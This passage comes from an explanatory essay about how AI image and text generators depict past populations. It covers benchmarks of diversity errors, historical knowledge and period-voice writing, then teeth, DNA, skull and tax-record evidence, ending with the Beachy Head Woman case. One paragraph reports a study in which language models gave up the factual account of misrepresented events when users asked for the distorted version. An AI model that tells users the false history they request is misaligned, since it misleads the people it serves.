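| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Any race can hold the role | 77.4 | 21% |

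On this conversion, the fall from 77.4 to 72.3 means that DALL·E 3 lost about six in every seven of its correct pictures. The true loss was probably smaller. Picking one of the seven groups at random would be right 14 per cent of the time, and it would be odd for DALL·E 3 to do much worse than that, as the conversion implies. Ties are a likely explanation. A picture with one face from each of five groups, all counted as dominant, scores 3/7 (43 per cent) even when the right group is among them. Diversity instructions would make such pictures more common, and a few could lower the average considerably.

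DALL·E 3 also drew too many racial groups when the prompts had no added instruction. Its diversity gap was 19 per cent, meaning the average picture contained about 1.3 more groups than the record supported. The two instructions raised this excess to 2.0 and 2.2 groups. DALL·E 3's rewriting step had probably already added a diversity instruction to the plain prompts. If so, the comparison understates the total error that such instructions cause.

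The study's most quoted figure overstates the loss of accuracy in a different way. Wan and colleagues report that instructions increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 182 per cent. That number averages DALL·E 3's results for race and gender, and most of the increase comes from gender. For the instruction asking for diverse groups, the gender results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical on all four measures. This looks like a copying error, so it would be unwise to rely on those results. For race alone, the average increase was 57 per cent.

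More variety did not always make the images less accurate. On the race records, the instructions raised the number of groups in 55 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell in 64 per cent of those, or about a third of all cases. In the other cases where the number of groups rose, there was no measurable loss of accuracy, and some of the added faces may have belonged there. Supplying historical facts along with the instructions recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

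DoFaiR cannot test calibration because its records contain no proportions. If a ship had both Black and White sailors, with White sailors in the majority, a picture with one Black sailor in ten would get the same scores as a picture with four in ten.

### What a face classifier can measure

Both benchmarks depend on FairFace, a classifier trained on about 108,500 pictures of faces. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić discarded any label that it assigned with less than 70 per cent confidence. They also ran a second classifier, DeepFace, on 5,000 pictures, and the two gave the same race label 91 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore fairly consistent, but their accuracy is harder to judge because a generated face does not belong to a real person whose ancestry could be checked. Wan and colleagues similarly stress that their labels describe traits visible in a picture, not anyone's identity.

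The models often imitate old media, which makes the labels even more doubtful. Most of Stable Diffusion XL's 17th-century pictures were engravings, and a face engraved in black ink on white paper does not show skin colour. The classifier had to rely on shading and the shape of the features, but its label was still counted if its confidence was high.

Misclassification distorts results most when the group of interest is small. If a model generated an English village of 1,000 people, all of whom any viewer would call White, a classifier that mislabels one face in twenty would count 50 of them as members of other groups. The village would then appear to match historical evidence for a 5 per cent minority. In a picture with six faces, the same error rate gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one mislabelled face, which would usually add a group that isn't there to DoFaiR's count. This might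 explain some of DALL·E 3's 1.3 extra groups, but hardly all of them.

Even a perfect classifier would miss some errors in generated images of London. It could detect a Cheapside filled with East Asian faces, but not that immigrants from the Low Countries were missing entirely, because modern racial labels do not distinguish aliens from natives.

### Rome, Neanderthals, New Zealand and newer generators

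Human judges with some expertise can catch things that a classifier cannot. *Bringing Rome to Life* (Ströbel, Guo et al., 2024) used 100 prompts based on scholarly texts about two Roman events: the triumph, a victory procession, and the Lupercalia, a festival whose runners struck people with strips of goat hide. DALL·E 3 generated six pictures for each prompt, and 21 advanced history students rated how well the pictures matched on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.46 for the triumph and 3.31 for the Lupercalia, roughly midway between capturing "some aspects" of the prompt and capturing "most". These ratings measure faithfulness to the prompt, so a picture of a procession could score 5 with an implausible crowd if the prompt didn't describe the crowd. A wrong software setting also left few pictures with more than one rating, so the researchers couldn't tell how far the students agreed.

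The study is more useful as a warning about automated judges. GPT-4o gave the same pictures an average of 4.09 for the triumph and 3.68 for the Lupercalia. When students had to choose which of two pictures better matched a prompt, GPT-4o agreed with them 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. HistVis used the same model to estimate its reference shares and to cast one of its three votes on anachronisms. Newer judges are probably better, but researchers would need to compare their judgments with historians' before relying on them.

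*Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (Magnani and Clindaniel, 2025) estimated how dated DALL·E 3's pictures of Neanderthals are by comparing hundreds of them with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly work published between 1923 and 2023. A model that scores the similarity between pictures and text found that the images came closest to the scholarship of the late 1980s and early 1990s. This dating is rough, since an image may resemble an abstract for reasons that have little to do with its date. The content of the pictures is clearer evidence of error. The most typical ones showed stooped, hairy figures with features too archaic for Neanderthals, and glass vessels and metal tools also appeared, tens of thousands of years too early. Heavily muscled males stood in the foreground of all the typical pictures, and a child appeared in only one.

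Flattening was even more obvious in pictures of New Zealand. In *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, Hellmann (2025) tested OpenAI's Sora with open-ended prompts about the country between the 1700s and the 1860s. Repeating a prompt gave nearly identical pictures. "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a forested valley with a few Māori figures as decoration, without the gardens and fortified settlements that the period should include. "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak, although Māori communities spent much of that decade resisting British forces. Hellmann gives no counts, so the study doesn't show how often these stereotypes occur.

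Buildings offer a firmer test, because architectural historians largely agree on what a style requires. For *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026), Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues collected 600 images from five commercial generators in January 2025, and two architectural historians scored them. On average, 42 per cent were accurate, ranging from 32 per cent for Microsoft's generator to 52 per cent for Google's Imagen 3. Accuracy was lower for rarer styles, and the generators confused medieval styles with their later revivals. They also over-decorated, getting about 95 per cent of the ornate Corinthian capitals (the carved tops of columns) right but only 5 per cent of the plainer Doric and Ionic ones. The study did not assess images of people, but if generators make similar mistakes with clothing, they might dress a London carter of 1350 in a Victorian pageant costume.

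Some other tests deliberately leave people out. *TempViz* did so because varying both the people and the dates would have mixed questions of stereotype and bias with questions about time. It included historical maps, on which a model's accuracy could be as low as 15 per cent. The best automated judge reached only 72 per cent on a measure that weights correct and incorrect pictures equally, so the researchers still needed human raters.

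Most tests of more recent generators have been broader. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, on 1,000 prompts developed with professional artists. GPT Image 2 came first, with an overall score of about 65. That score combines 56 criteria, from anatomy to world knowledge, so it is a poor measure of whether a model gets the demographics of a medieval crowd right.

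The models that HistVis and DoFaiR tested are several generations old. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of generators documented up to 1 October 2026, covers GPT Image 2.5, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, none of which existed when those benchmarks collected their images. The newest models could understate or exaggerate the diversity of historical populations at quite different rates from those measured in 2024.

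## How well do text generators describe past populations?

A written answer about a past population can give a range, name its evidence and report that scholars disagree, none of which a picture can easily do. For example, it can say that historians' estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million, as Hauser, Kondor and colleagues note in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*.

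Language models can hedge, but they don't always do so. A model may give one figure without qualification, or write a story, where a hedge would be awkward. Hedging well also requires knowledge of the subject and the ability to tell a documented fact from a historian's inference.

### What models know about past societies

HiST-LLM, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tests both kinds of knowledge. Hauser and colleagues built it by turning 36,000 entries from the Seshat Global History Databank, covering some 600 societies, into multiple-choice questions. Since 2011, Seshat's researchers have been recording what scholars know about past societies around the world. Each question asks whether something, such as writing, was "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent" in a given society and period. The "inferred" answers are for cases where historians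 lack direct evidence and reason from indirect clues, as they often must when working out who lived in a medieval town.

"Present" was the right answer to 47 per cent of the questions, so a model could have scored 47 per cent by always choosing it. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy on each of the four answers, which gives that strategy 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The seven models they tested in August 2024 scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0 per cent (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo had scored 95.8 per cent on a standard test of high-school world history. When only presence or absence counted, the best score was 63.2 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, so the models had trouble telling presence from absence as well as evidence from inference.

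GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.2 per cent on Latin America, 44.4 per cent on Europe, 42.6 per cent on sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 per cent on Oceania. It was also less accurate on later periods, scoring about 55 per cent for 8000–6000 BC, 43.8 per cent for AD 1000–1500 and 38.7 per cent after 1500. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope well with the limited knowledge of early periods but struggle with the complexity of later ones. The databank has biases because its compilers relied mostly on English-language scholarship, and experts had reviewed only 14,000 of its 36,000 entries.

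Later tests also found gaps. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) notes that models in a 2025 benchmark, HiBenchLLM, did worse on non-Anglophone content, including French. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students on questions about the Chinese imperial examination. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning and essay writing, but at explaining terms and answering factual questions they were far behind historians who could consult reference works. A model can therefore write a persuasive account of a medieval town but get the meaning of "alien" or "foreign" wrong.

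### Writing as someone from the period

A user may also want a story or speech in the voice of a past person, which requires a model to leave out modern knowledge and attitudes. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A classifier that estimates publication dates most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples.

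The researchers then chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. Doctors, for instance, often blamed beri-beri on a fungus, when the cause is a poor diet. For each subject, expert readers saw four unlabelled answers and had to pick the one from a real period book. They picked the real one 56 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10 per cent of the time. They picked the answer from a smaller model, which had received $29.50 of extra training on about 200 period passages, 30 per cent of the time.

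In an earlier round, three experts judged answers one by one and found it hard. They had to decide, for example, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" An answer can be anachronistic if it gives a writer of 1914 the attitudes of 2025, or a caricature if it makes the writer more bigoted than the sources support.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many questions specify a writer as well as a date. One asks how Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist historian writing in 1922, judged the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu's answer was that Indians themselves had led the way. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report, which gave the credit to Macaulay. Both are authentic period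 opinions, so a model that knows only what "people then" thought could not choose between them.

The newest models did very well on the factual questions, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 96.1 compared with 65.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 was best at writing a passage that suits a given context, scoring 71.7 compared with GPT-4o's 26.0, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. A ten-point lead raises the chance that a person prefers the better model's answer by only about five percentage points, so these gaps would seem smaller to a reader than the scores suggest. An AI judge did the scoring, although the researchers checked its rankings against those of six people.

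GPT-6 Astra's prose usually sounded as if it had been written within four years of the requested date. The remaining problem was exaggeration, such as nineteenth-century characters who said "thee" and "thou" where real speakers would not have, and women who were sometimes implausibly pious. The models could often detect such flaws, choosing the authentic answer over one of their own poor ones 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

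All these tests depend on what people published, which favours the educated and well-off. As the researchers acknowledge, a model meant to represent a random sample of people on the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build. Building one for 1350 would be even harder.

### Models that learned only from old texts

Another approach is to exclude all modern text from the training data. Talkie, announced in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), was trained only on English text published before 1931. Similar projects include *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which uses Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which uses pre-modern works in Classical Chinese.

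It is hard to keep later material out of models meant to represent the past. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that Talkie correctly named the US president of 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and chatbot training normally uses examples written by modern people or AI systems. For their own model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

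Whether models trained on historical text beat modern ones depends on the measure. Talkie came first among openly available models when *Chronologic* measured how much probability each model assigned to the authentic answer compared with the wrong ones. When the models wrote their own passages, Talkie scored 32.9, less than half of GPT-5.6's score. It also tended to sound about 13 years too modern, probably because more of its training text comes from the end of the period. It could be useful for research on how people wrote, where its probabilities matter more than fluent conversation.

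A conversation with such a model can still change someone's picture of the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and to guess how it would judge various moral situations. Talking with Talkie weakened people's belief that past societies were more moral than today's. The experiment measured how modern people's views changed after talking with a model of published text, and Yakura and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish what people in the 1920s believed.

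In any case, Talkie would be a poor guide to London in 1350, because it could only repeat what writers before 1931 thought about the Middle Ages, including their racial theories. TypewriterLM, whose training text starts in 1700 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, would have the same problem. Modern models may do better, but Whittle (2026) writes in *Chaucer in the age of AI* that little is known about how well AI handles the distant past, and that medieval public life is not a priority for developers.

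### Describing sensitive historical images

Language models also describe existing images. Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Century*, collected 1,500 images from Wikipedia linked to conflict, oppression, discrimination and reform, mostly from the last century or so. They asked four models to describe each image and give its historical context, then evaluated the responses for accuracy, thoroughness and objectivity, criteria taken from museum and archive guidelines.

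People with research experience rated the descriptions of 63 of the images. They agreed that GPT-4o had correctly identified the subject in 45.5 per cent of its descriptions and Claude 3 Opus in 12.2 per cent. The four models scored between 26 and 38 per cent for not presenting opinions as facts. AI judges, which rated descriptions of all 1,500 images, gave higher scores, including 70 per cent for GPT-4o on this measure. The task was hard because the models saw each image without a caption, and some images show little that identifies an event.

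When models misidentified an image, they tended to describe a familiar American subject in detail. One photograph shows two Rwandan human rights activists with an American ambassador. A model described all three as African American and explained how the picture documented Black achievement after the civil rights movement, when "three formally dressed people, not identified" would have been accurate. In another case, a model mistook a map of Ethiopia's civil war for a map of the Republic of Texas.

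*'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,800 captions that Midjourney wrote for photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonised people on display. The captions consistently described the people shown from a colonial viewpoint, and 41.6 per cent reduced them to a supposed essence.

### The two errors in prose

Anachronistic insertion in prose can involve attitudes and social relations as well as people. In a story set in a Norfolk village in 1300, the miller, the priest and the reeve might have the mixed origins of a modern city office's staff and debate as equals whether a serf's daughter should be free to marry whomever she likes. Even if every tool and garment were correct, the story would show a society that did not exist. A single foreign-born miller would be a much smaller problem, because he could be an exception in an otherwise accurate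 village. The potato kingdom described earlier is also a textual case, since GPT-4 wrote the Filipino man into the prompt before DALL·E 3 drew him.

Prose that flattens a population often contains sentences such as "The medieval peasant rose at dawn, ate coarse bread and feared God." This is hard to call false, but it could describe someone from Kent or Castile in any of five centuries. It doesn't distinguish a family with thirty acres from a hired shepherd, or someone born in the village from someone who came there for work, so a reader might conclude that everyone farmed and nobody moved.

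Evidence of flattening goes well beyond the Middle Ages. Magnani and Clindaniel generated 200 short texts about a Neanderthal's day with GPT-3.5. With a plain prompt, 82 per cent of the texts matched none of the main themes in scholarly abstracts. Telling the model that it was an expert reduced this to 51 per cent. The texts most resembled scholarship of the early 1960s. A typical text described a hunt, a shared meal and an evening by the fire, and in one "expert" text the men hunted while the women gathered plants. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports that gpt-4o-mini, asked for stories from many countries, mostly produced the same one, about someone who revives a small town, with a few national stereotypes added. When the Exeter Medieval Studies Blog asked an early ChatGPT for medieval French poetry, it got an emerald-eyed lady, castle walls and "the noble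 Crusades". Newer models write better, but the exaggerated piety in *Chronologic* suggests that they still produce stock characters.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a student asks whether there were any people of African descent in London in 1350. The answers below are invented for illustration.

A text generator would be overconfident if it answered, "No. Medieval England was entirely white, and the first Africans arrived under the Tudors." That would mistake a lack of familiar records for proof of absence, and the seventh-century burials on the south coast contradict it.

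A text generator would be overconfident if it answered, "Yes. Science has proved that medieval London was as diverse as the city is today." This answer presents findings from a few graves as a fact about the whole city and omits the dispute over the method.

A well-supported answer would be, "London probably had some residents of African ancestry at the time of the plague, but nobody knows how many. Researchers have classified several people from the city's plague cemeteries as having African ancestry, based on their skulls. Other scholars doubt that skulls reliably show ancestry. Even if the classifications are right, the people in those graves may not be typical of the city, so any percentage is uncertain."

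A model can also hedge badly, for instance by answering, "Scholars disagree, and both views are equally valid." Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) call this false balance in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* They tested five medium-sized models on 500 events from roughly the past century that governments or political movements have misrepresented, such as a Soviet nuclear accident that officials covered up. With neutral requests, 11 to 32 per cent of answers did not support the factual account. When users asked for the distorted version, 81 to 97 per cent did not. A student who wanted either of the overconfident answers about London could therefore probably get it.

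Unlike the Soviet question, the London question is disputed among scholars, and a good answer has to report the dispute. But it doesn't need to give the two sides equal space or present them with equal confidence. The case for "at least a few" is much stronger than the case for any particular percentage, and describing the subject only as controversial would leave out this difference.

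## What can teeth, DNA, skulls and tax records show about who lived where?

Teeth, DNA and tax lists would each show something different about Alice, the invented London shopkeeper, and each can mislead in a different way. Specialists also estimate ancestry from skulls, but this method is the most doubtful of the four.

Ancestry and place of upbringing are easy to confuse. In *Isotopes and aDNA*, Leggett compares the teeth and ancient DNA of a few people buried at Buckland, an early medieval cemetery near Dover. The man in grave 323 had entirely continental northern European ancestry but was probably born locally. The teenage girl in grave 347 had the same type of ancestry, but she spent her early childhood outside Kent and moved there after the age of eight. An illustrator would have no visible trait to use to show which of them was the newcomer.

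The word "probably" matters here, because the man's teeth fit large parts of Europe as well as they fit Kent.

### Teeth: a rough guide to childhood

Tooth enamel forms in childhood, and the body never renews it. According to Jobling and Millard's review, *Isotopic and Genetic Evidence for Migration in Medieval England*, enamel forms from birth to age three in the first molar, from three to eight in the second and from nine to thirteen in the third. Enamel also withstands burial better than bone does. Isotope analysis measures forms of an element that differ slightly in mass, and the useful elements for medieval England are strontium and oxygen.

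The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 in a rock depends on the rock's age and how much rubidium it started with, because radioactive rubidium decays into strontium-87. Weathering releases strontium into the soil, plants take it up, and it ends up in the teeth of children who eat local food. If the ratio in a skeleton's teeth doesn't match the area around its grave, the person probably grew up elsewhere.

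A strontium ratio that matches the local range shows much less than one that doesn't. All the chalk of southern England has a ratio of about 0.7073 to 0.7078, and the chalk of northern France should be similar. A migrant from Arras to Salisbury would look local, while a migrant from Cardiff would not. Migrants are especially difficult to identify in London. *Isotopic biographies reveal horse rearing and trading networks in medieval London*, a study of horse teeth, puts the city's range at about 0.709 to 0.710, which large areas of England and parts of Wales and Scotland share. Medieval London also brought in food from far away, which blurs the local signal. Sea fish could blur it further, since the ocean's ratio of 0.7092 falls inside London's range.

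The oxygen in teeth comes mostly from drinking water. Water containing the heavier form, oxygen-18, condenses first, so clouds lose it as they move inland and into colder regions. Rain in eastern England contains less of it than rain in the west, and the pattern continues across Europe, so oxygen can suggest roughly which direction a migrant came from. But boiling, brewing and stewing raise the proportion of oxygen-18, and milk, including breast milk, has a higher proportion than drinking water. A child raised on ale and stew in Norfolk could therefore appear to come from somewhere warmer.

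The comparison maps mostly rely on modern water, although the climate has changed since the Middle Ages. *Human tissue oxygen and strontium isotope values in North America* found that even in modern people, local tap water accounted for only 43 per cent of the variation in tooth enamel. Lightfoot and O'Connell's survey of published results, *On the Use of Biomineral Oxygen Isotope Data to Identify Human Migrants* (2016), found that values from different parts of Europe overlap too much for oxygen alone to identify a homeland. They still consider oxygen a valid way to spot first-generation migrants, but a difficult one with fewer than about 25 people. Only a handful of the 31 English sites that Jobling and Millard list have that many oxygen measurements.

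Some supposed migrants were, or at least could have been, locals. Researchers concluded that a man with leprosy, buried at Great Chesterford in Essex in the fifth or early sixth century, had come from the Continent. But Jobling and Millard point out that his strontium ratio occurs within ten kilometres of his grave and that his oxygen isotopes fit eastern England. At Riccall in Yorkshire, archaeologists thought they had found part of the army that Harald Hardrada lost in 1066. But the dead included men, women and children, and radiocarbon dating showed that they had died over several centuries. When researchers remeasured the oxygen isotopes of twelve of them, all the results were compatible with local origins.

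Richard III's remains provide a rare check, because historians know where he lived. His enamel fits western England, including Ludlow, where he spent part of his childhood. The high oxygen value in one of his ribs may reflect the wine he drank as king, though Jobling and Millard call this speculative.

### DNA: ancestry without a birthplace

Ancient DNA usually survives as damaged fragments of 40 to 60 base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. Geneticists read the fragments that cover places where people's genomes are known to differ, then compare the results with those from many other people, living and dead. Any two copies of the human genome differ by about 0.1 per cent, but these differences correlate with geography because people have mostly had children with others who lived nearby. Genome-wide data cover many lines of descent, so they give a fairly balanced picture of someone's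 ancestry.

The Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so it traces one line of a man's ancestry and can mislead about the rest. Jobling and Millard describe an African type carried by 39 per cent of the men sampled who shared one British surname. Genealogists traced the carriers to two men born in the Leeds area in the 1780s, but nobody knows when the type reached Britain. It could have come with a Roman soldier or, from the sixteenth century onwards, through trade with Africa, including the slave trade. The rest of these men's DNA probably has no detectable African contribution, and they look like their neighbours.

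DNA also reveals distant origins much more clearly than nearby ones, so in southern England, migrants from Africa would stand out more than migrants from the Low Countries. A genetic survey of a medieval town there could identify one resident with African ancestry and miss fifty Flemings. An illustrator who relied only on that survey would leave out the larger group of foreigners.

The comparison group also matters. One large study of modern Britons used people living in Copenhagen to represent Danish ancestry, and critics doubted whether they were a good stand-in for the Vikings.

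Testing both the DNA and the teeth of the same skeleton can resolve some of these doubts. One man in a Roman cemetery in York had DNA closest to that of modern Palestinians, Jordanians and Syrians, which suggests Middle Eastern ancestry. The strontium and oxygen in his teeth differed from those of the others buried there and suggest that he also grew up in the Middle East. When Jobling and Millard wrote, this was the only English site where researchers had published both kinds of evidence for the same people.

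### Predicting colouring from genes

Most genetic differences have no visible effect, but some influence the colour of eyes, hair and skin. The standard tool for predicting these colours from DNA, HIrisPlex-S, uses 41 genetic markers and was developed for police work. It gives a probability for each of three eye colours, four hair colours and five skin categories, from "very pale" to "dark to black". According to *Development and Validation of MPS-Based System for Human Appearance Prediction*, the model is based on data from 9,466 people for eye colour but only 1,423 for skin colour.

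The tool separates dark from light better than it separates one light shade from another. Its specificity, the share of people without a given shade whom it correctly rules out, is typically 97 or 98 per cent for darker hair and skin, but between 63 and 77 per cent for light skin and for blond to brown hair (Maróti, Nyerki and colleagues, 2026, *Robust imputation-based method for eye, hair, and skin colour prediction*). Most of the visible variety in an English village was probably among the lighter shades, where the tool is weakest. It also works less well for some populations. *Advancement in Human Face Prediction Using DNA* reports that an earlier version for eye colour was over 90 per cent accurate at telling blue from brown in Dutch people, but about 70 per cent accurate in a Pakistani test on degraded samples.

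Old DNA adds another source of error because much of the genome is missing. Maróti and colleagues fill the gaps by imputation, which infers missing markers from neighbouring ones that people usually inherit together. They tested this on modern genomes after deleting most of the data. Imputation missed 6 per cent of the red-haired cases with an average of two readings of each position, 15 per cent with one reading, and 39 per cent with a tenth of a reading. Most ancient genomes fall within that range of readings. The test reused the same eight red-haired people, so the exact rates are uncertain, but portraits based on such data would probably include too few redheads.

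### Skulls and the groups they are compared with

In the skull-trait method, a specialist scores features by eye, such as the width of the nasal opening, the shape of its lower edge and the distance between the eye sockets. The specialist then works out which reference group most often has that combination. Researchers used this method to make the disputed African identifications in London's plague cemeteries. Related methods measure the skull's shape instead.

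Methods that assign skeletons to ancestral groups can only choose among the groups they include. Plomp, Dobney and Collard (2021), in *A 3D basicranial shape-based assessment of local and continental northwest European ancestry*, used 34 points on the base of each skull to compare Anglo-Saxons with 101 earlier skulls from southern England and 46 from Iron Age Denmark. A computer assigned each Anglo-Saxon to the group it resembled more, or to neither if neither reached 55 per cent. A Frisian or a Spaniard would therefore have been classified as British, Danish or unknown. The researchers chose Denmark partly because skeletons from the other likely homelands, northern Germany and the Netherlands, were less well preserved.

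Ancestry is also hard to infer from skeletons because groups overlap. Walton, Marsh and colleagues point out in *Beachy Head Woman* (2025) that skeletal traits often vary as much within an ancestry group as between groups and do not fall into separate clusters. A feature that is common in one population may be uncommon, rather than absent, in another. As with face classifiers, even a small error rate can then produce an apparent minority in a population that had none.

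### What clerks wrote down

Written records cover far more people than bones do. Jobling and Millard count 446 isotope analyses from English sites spanning more than eleven centuries, while a single tax could list thousands of people in one year. But tax collectors didn't need to describe anyone's skin or hair to work out who owed what, so the 1483 tax list gives the origin of Benedict and Antonia Calaman but not their appearance.

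Alice would have been liable for the poll tax of 1381. The list would probably have given her name, the sum she paid and perhaps her trade, with no mention of Bruges or her great-grandfather from Tunis. The taxes on aliens, which began in 1440, recorded people born abroad, so they left out immigrants' English-born children. Clerks also anglicised many foreign names, so historians can't identify some immigrants even from a complete list.

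People also avoided taxes. The poll tax of 1377 counted about 1.36 million payers and the heavier tax of 1381 only about 900,000, far too steep a fall for deaths to explain. Even the 1377 tax left out beggars and children under fourteen. Court records include some people whom collectors missed, but mostly those who owed money, broke a rule or accused someone else of doing so.

### Who is missing from the sample

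In parts of early medieval England most people cremated their dead. Burning erases the oxygen signal, and geneticists still lack reliable DNA from ancient cremations. Researchers have only recently learned to measure strontium in cremated bone. Acid soils destroy skeletons in much of the uplands and the west. Archaeologists also dig mostly where someone is about to build, usually in the lowlands.

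For the later Middle Ages, part of the gap is social, because the skeletons studied may represent friars, patrons and hospital inmates better than ordinary parishioners. Most people were buried in parish churchyards, which usually stayed in use and are rarely excavated. Most monastic cemeteries closed when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and later building work has uncovered more of these than of churchyards.

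For the early period, researchers have favoured testing skeletons from graves with datable objects, which tend to be those of better-off people. They have also concentrated on places where they expected to find migrants, such as Viking burials. Suppose that a cemetery has 200 graves and that ten of the dead grew up elsewhere. If archaeologists can afford to test only the twenty most unusual graves, and six of the ten migrants are in them, 30 per cent of their sample will be migrants, compared with 5 per cent of the whole cemetery.

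The error can also go the other way, because many migrants came from places whose chemistry matches England's. The two errors may not cancel out. A project on the Beaker people of prehistoric Britain avoided some of the bias by testing 264 samples from a broad cross-section of burials, and it found movement in places where archaeologists hadn't expected any. Few medieval English cemeteries have been sampled as broadly.

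### Beachy Head Woman

The changing origins proposed for Beachy Head Woman, a Roman-era skeleton from southern England, show how several of these methods can mislead researchers. In 2012, staff on a project to study more than 200 skeletons in Eastbourne's collections found her bones in the town hall basement, in a box labelled "Beachy Head (1959)". No record of an excavation has turned up. She was about 1.52 metres tall and died between the ages of 18 and 25. Radiocarbon dating puts her death between AD 129 and 311.

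In 2013 specialists at the University of Dundee examined her skull and found features consistent with sub-Saharan African ancestry, including widely spaced eye sockets, a low nasal bridge, a grooved lower edge to the nasal opening and a slightly projecting jaw. They warned that such judgements are difficult because skulls vary so much within populations. The strontium and oxygen in her teeth were consistent with a childhood on the south coast of England, though parts of the Continent have similar values and could not be ruled out. Together, the two results suggested that she was of African descent and had grown up in Sussex.

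The Dundee team also reconstructed her face, basing its shape on the bones and using standards that do not depend on ancestry. They chose brown eyes, mid-tone skin and a dark brown wig with loose curls because these occur in sub-Saharan Africa but are also common elsewhere. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but viewers could not see the reasoning.

Later accounts soon dropped the warnings. Archaeology's news item *England's “Beachy Head Lady” Was Sub-Saharan Roman* stated her origin as a fact. In 2016 the historian David Olusoga called her "the first black Briton known to us" in a book, and featured her in a BBC series, which put up a plaque in the village of East Dean. The plaque described her as "of African origin", without qualification, according to the Cyprus Mail's *How did a woman believed to be from Cyprus end up* (2023).

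In 2017 researchers at the Natural History Museum extracted DNA from her skull. They read too little of it to publish, but the data suggested an eastern Mediterranean origin rather than a recent African one. To reconcile this with the evidence from her teeth, they proposed that she might have been born in Cyprus and moved to Eastbourne as a young child. The press still reported the idea, without its caveats, as it had the African origin. By 2022 Jo Seaman, the archaeologist who had first studied her, had written that DNA analysis had "concluded" that her ancestry was most likely from Cyprus.

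The village then removed the plaque. The Spectator's *Why did scientists think the Beachy Head Lady was African?* (2025) dates the removal to 2022, but Cyprus Mail reported in October 2023 that the parish council had voted that week to remove it. The report written at the time is more likely to be right. The plaque was based on one doubtful result and removed because of another, and both turned out to be wrong.

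In 2024 the museum's team tested her DNA again, using a method that picks out human fragments at known points of variation. This time they read more than 80 per cent of about 1.2 million such points at least five times each. Walton and colleagues reported in December 2025 that her DNA was closest to that of rural people in Roman-era Britain and had no more in common with that of sub-Saharan Africans than theirs did.

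Some reports of the new result again claimed too much. In Guy's *Story of ‘first Black Briton’ rewritten by advances in ancient DNA technology*, CNN said the DNA revealed that she was born in southern England, but DNA cannot show where someone was born. The evidence for her birthplace is still the 2013 isotope analysis, the only original finding that has held up, and it also allows for parts of continental Europe. A childhood on the south coast is by far the most likely explanation, because her ancestry also points there.

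The museum and CNN also simplified her colouring. HIrisPlex-S gave a 91 per cent probability of blue eyes and 96 per cent of light hair. For skin, it gave 71 per cent to "intermediate", 20 per cent to the two paler categories and 9 per cent to the two darker ones. The paper calls her skin intermediate, between pale and dark, but the museum's article called it light and CNN called it fair.

The new face, made in 2025, is a scan of the 2013 model with the colours changed to match these predictions. The nose, jaw and mouth are the same in both versions. People saw an African woman and then a northern European one mostly because of the paint and the wig, which represent skin colour and hair that bones don't show.

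Thomas Booth, a bioarchaeologist at the Francis Crick Institute who was not involved, told CNN that the case might lead to a reckoning over whether skull methods are fit for purpose. Walton and colleagues think that older identifications based on skulls, or on DNA that was never properly authenticated, may need reassessment. We can't tell from one failure how often skull methods are wrong, and the early DNA result also failed. But the case is a good reason not to put a skull-based ancestry on a plaque without other evidence.

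Even without her, there is evidence of Africans in Roman Britain. The Spectator points to a tombstone near Hadrian's Wall for a freed slave called Victor the Moor and to a unit of Moorish soldiers stationed on the wall. It also cites a woman buried in York with an ivory bangle and describes her North African descent as confidently established. The evidence for the York woman is weaker than the inscriptions, because researchers inferred her ancestry partly from her skull.

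Walton and colleagues list books, teaching materials and academic papers that repeat the earlier claim of an African origin, and in August 2025 a local website's page, *Beachy Head Woman*, still gave that origin as the result of forensic analysis. If a language model was trained on such material, its data probably included many more copies of the earlier claim than of the correction.

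## Who lived in early medieval England, and how different was Sicily?

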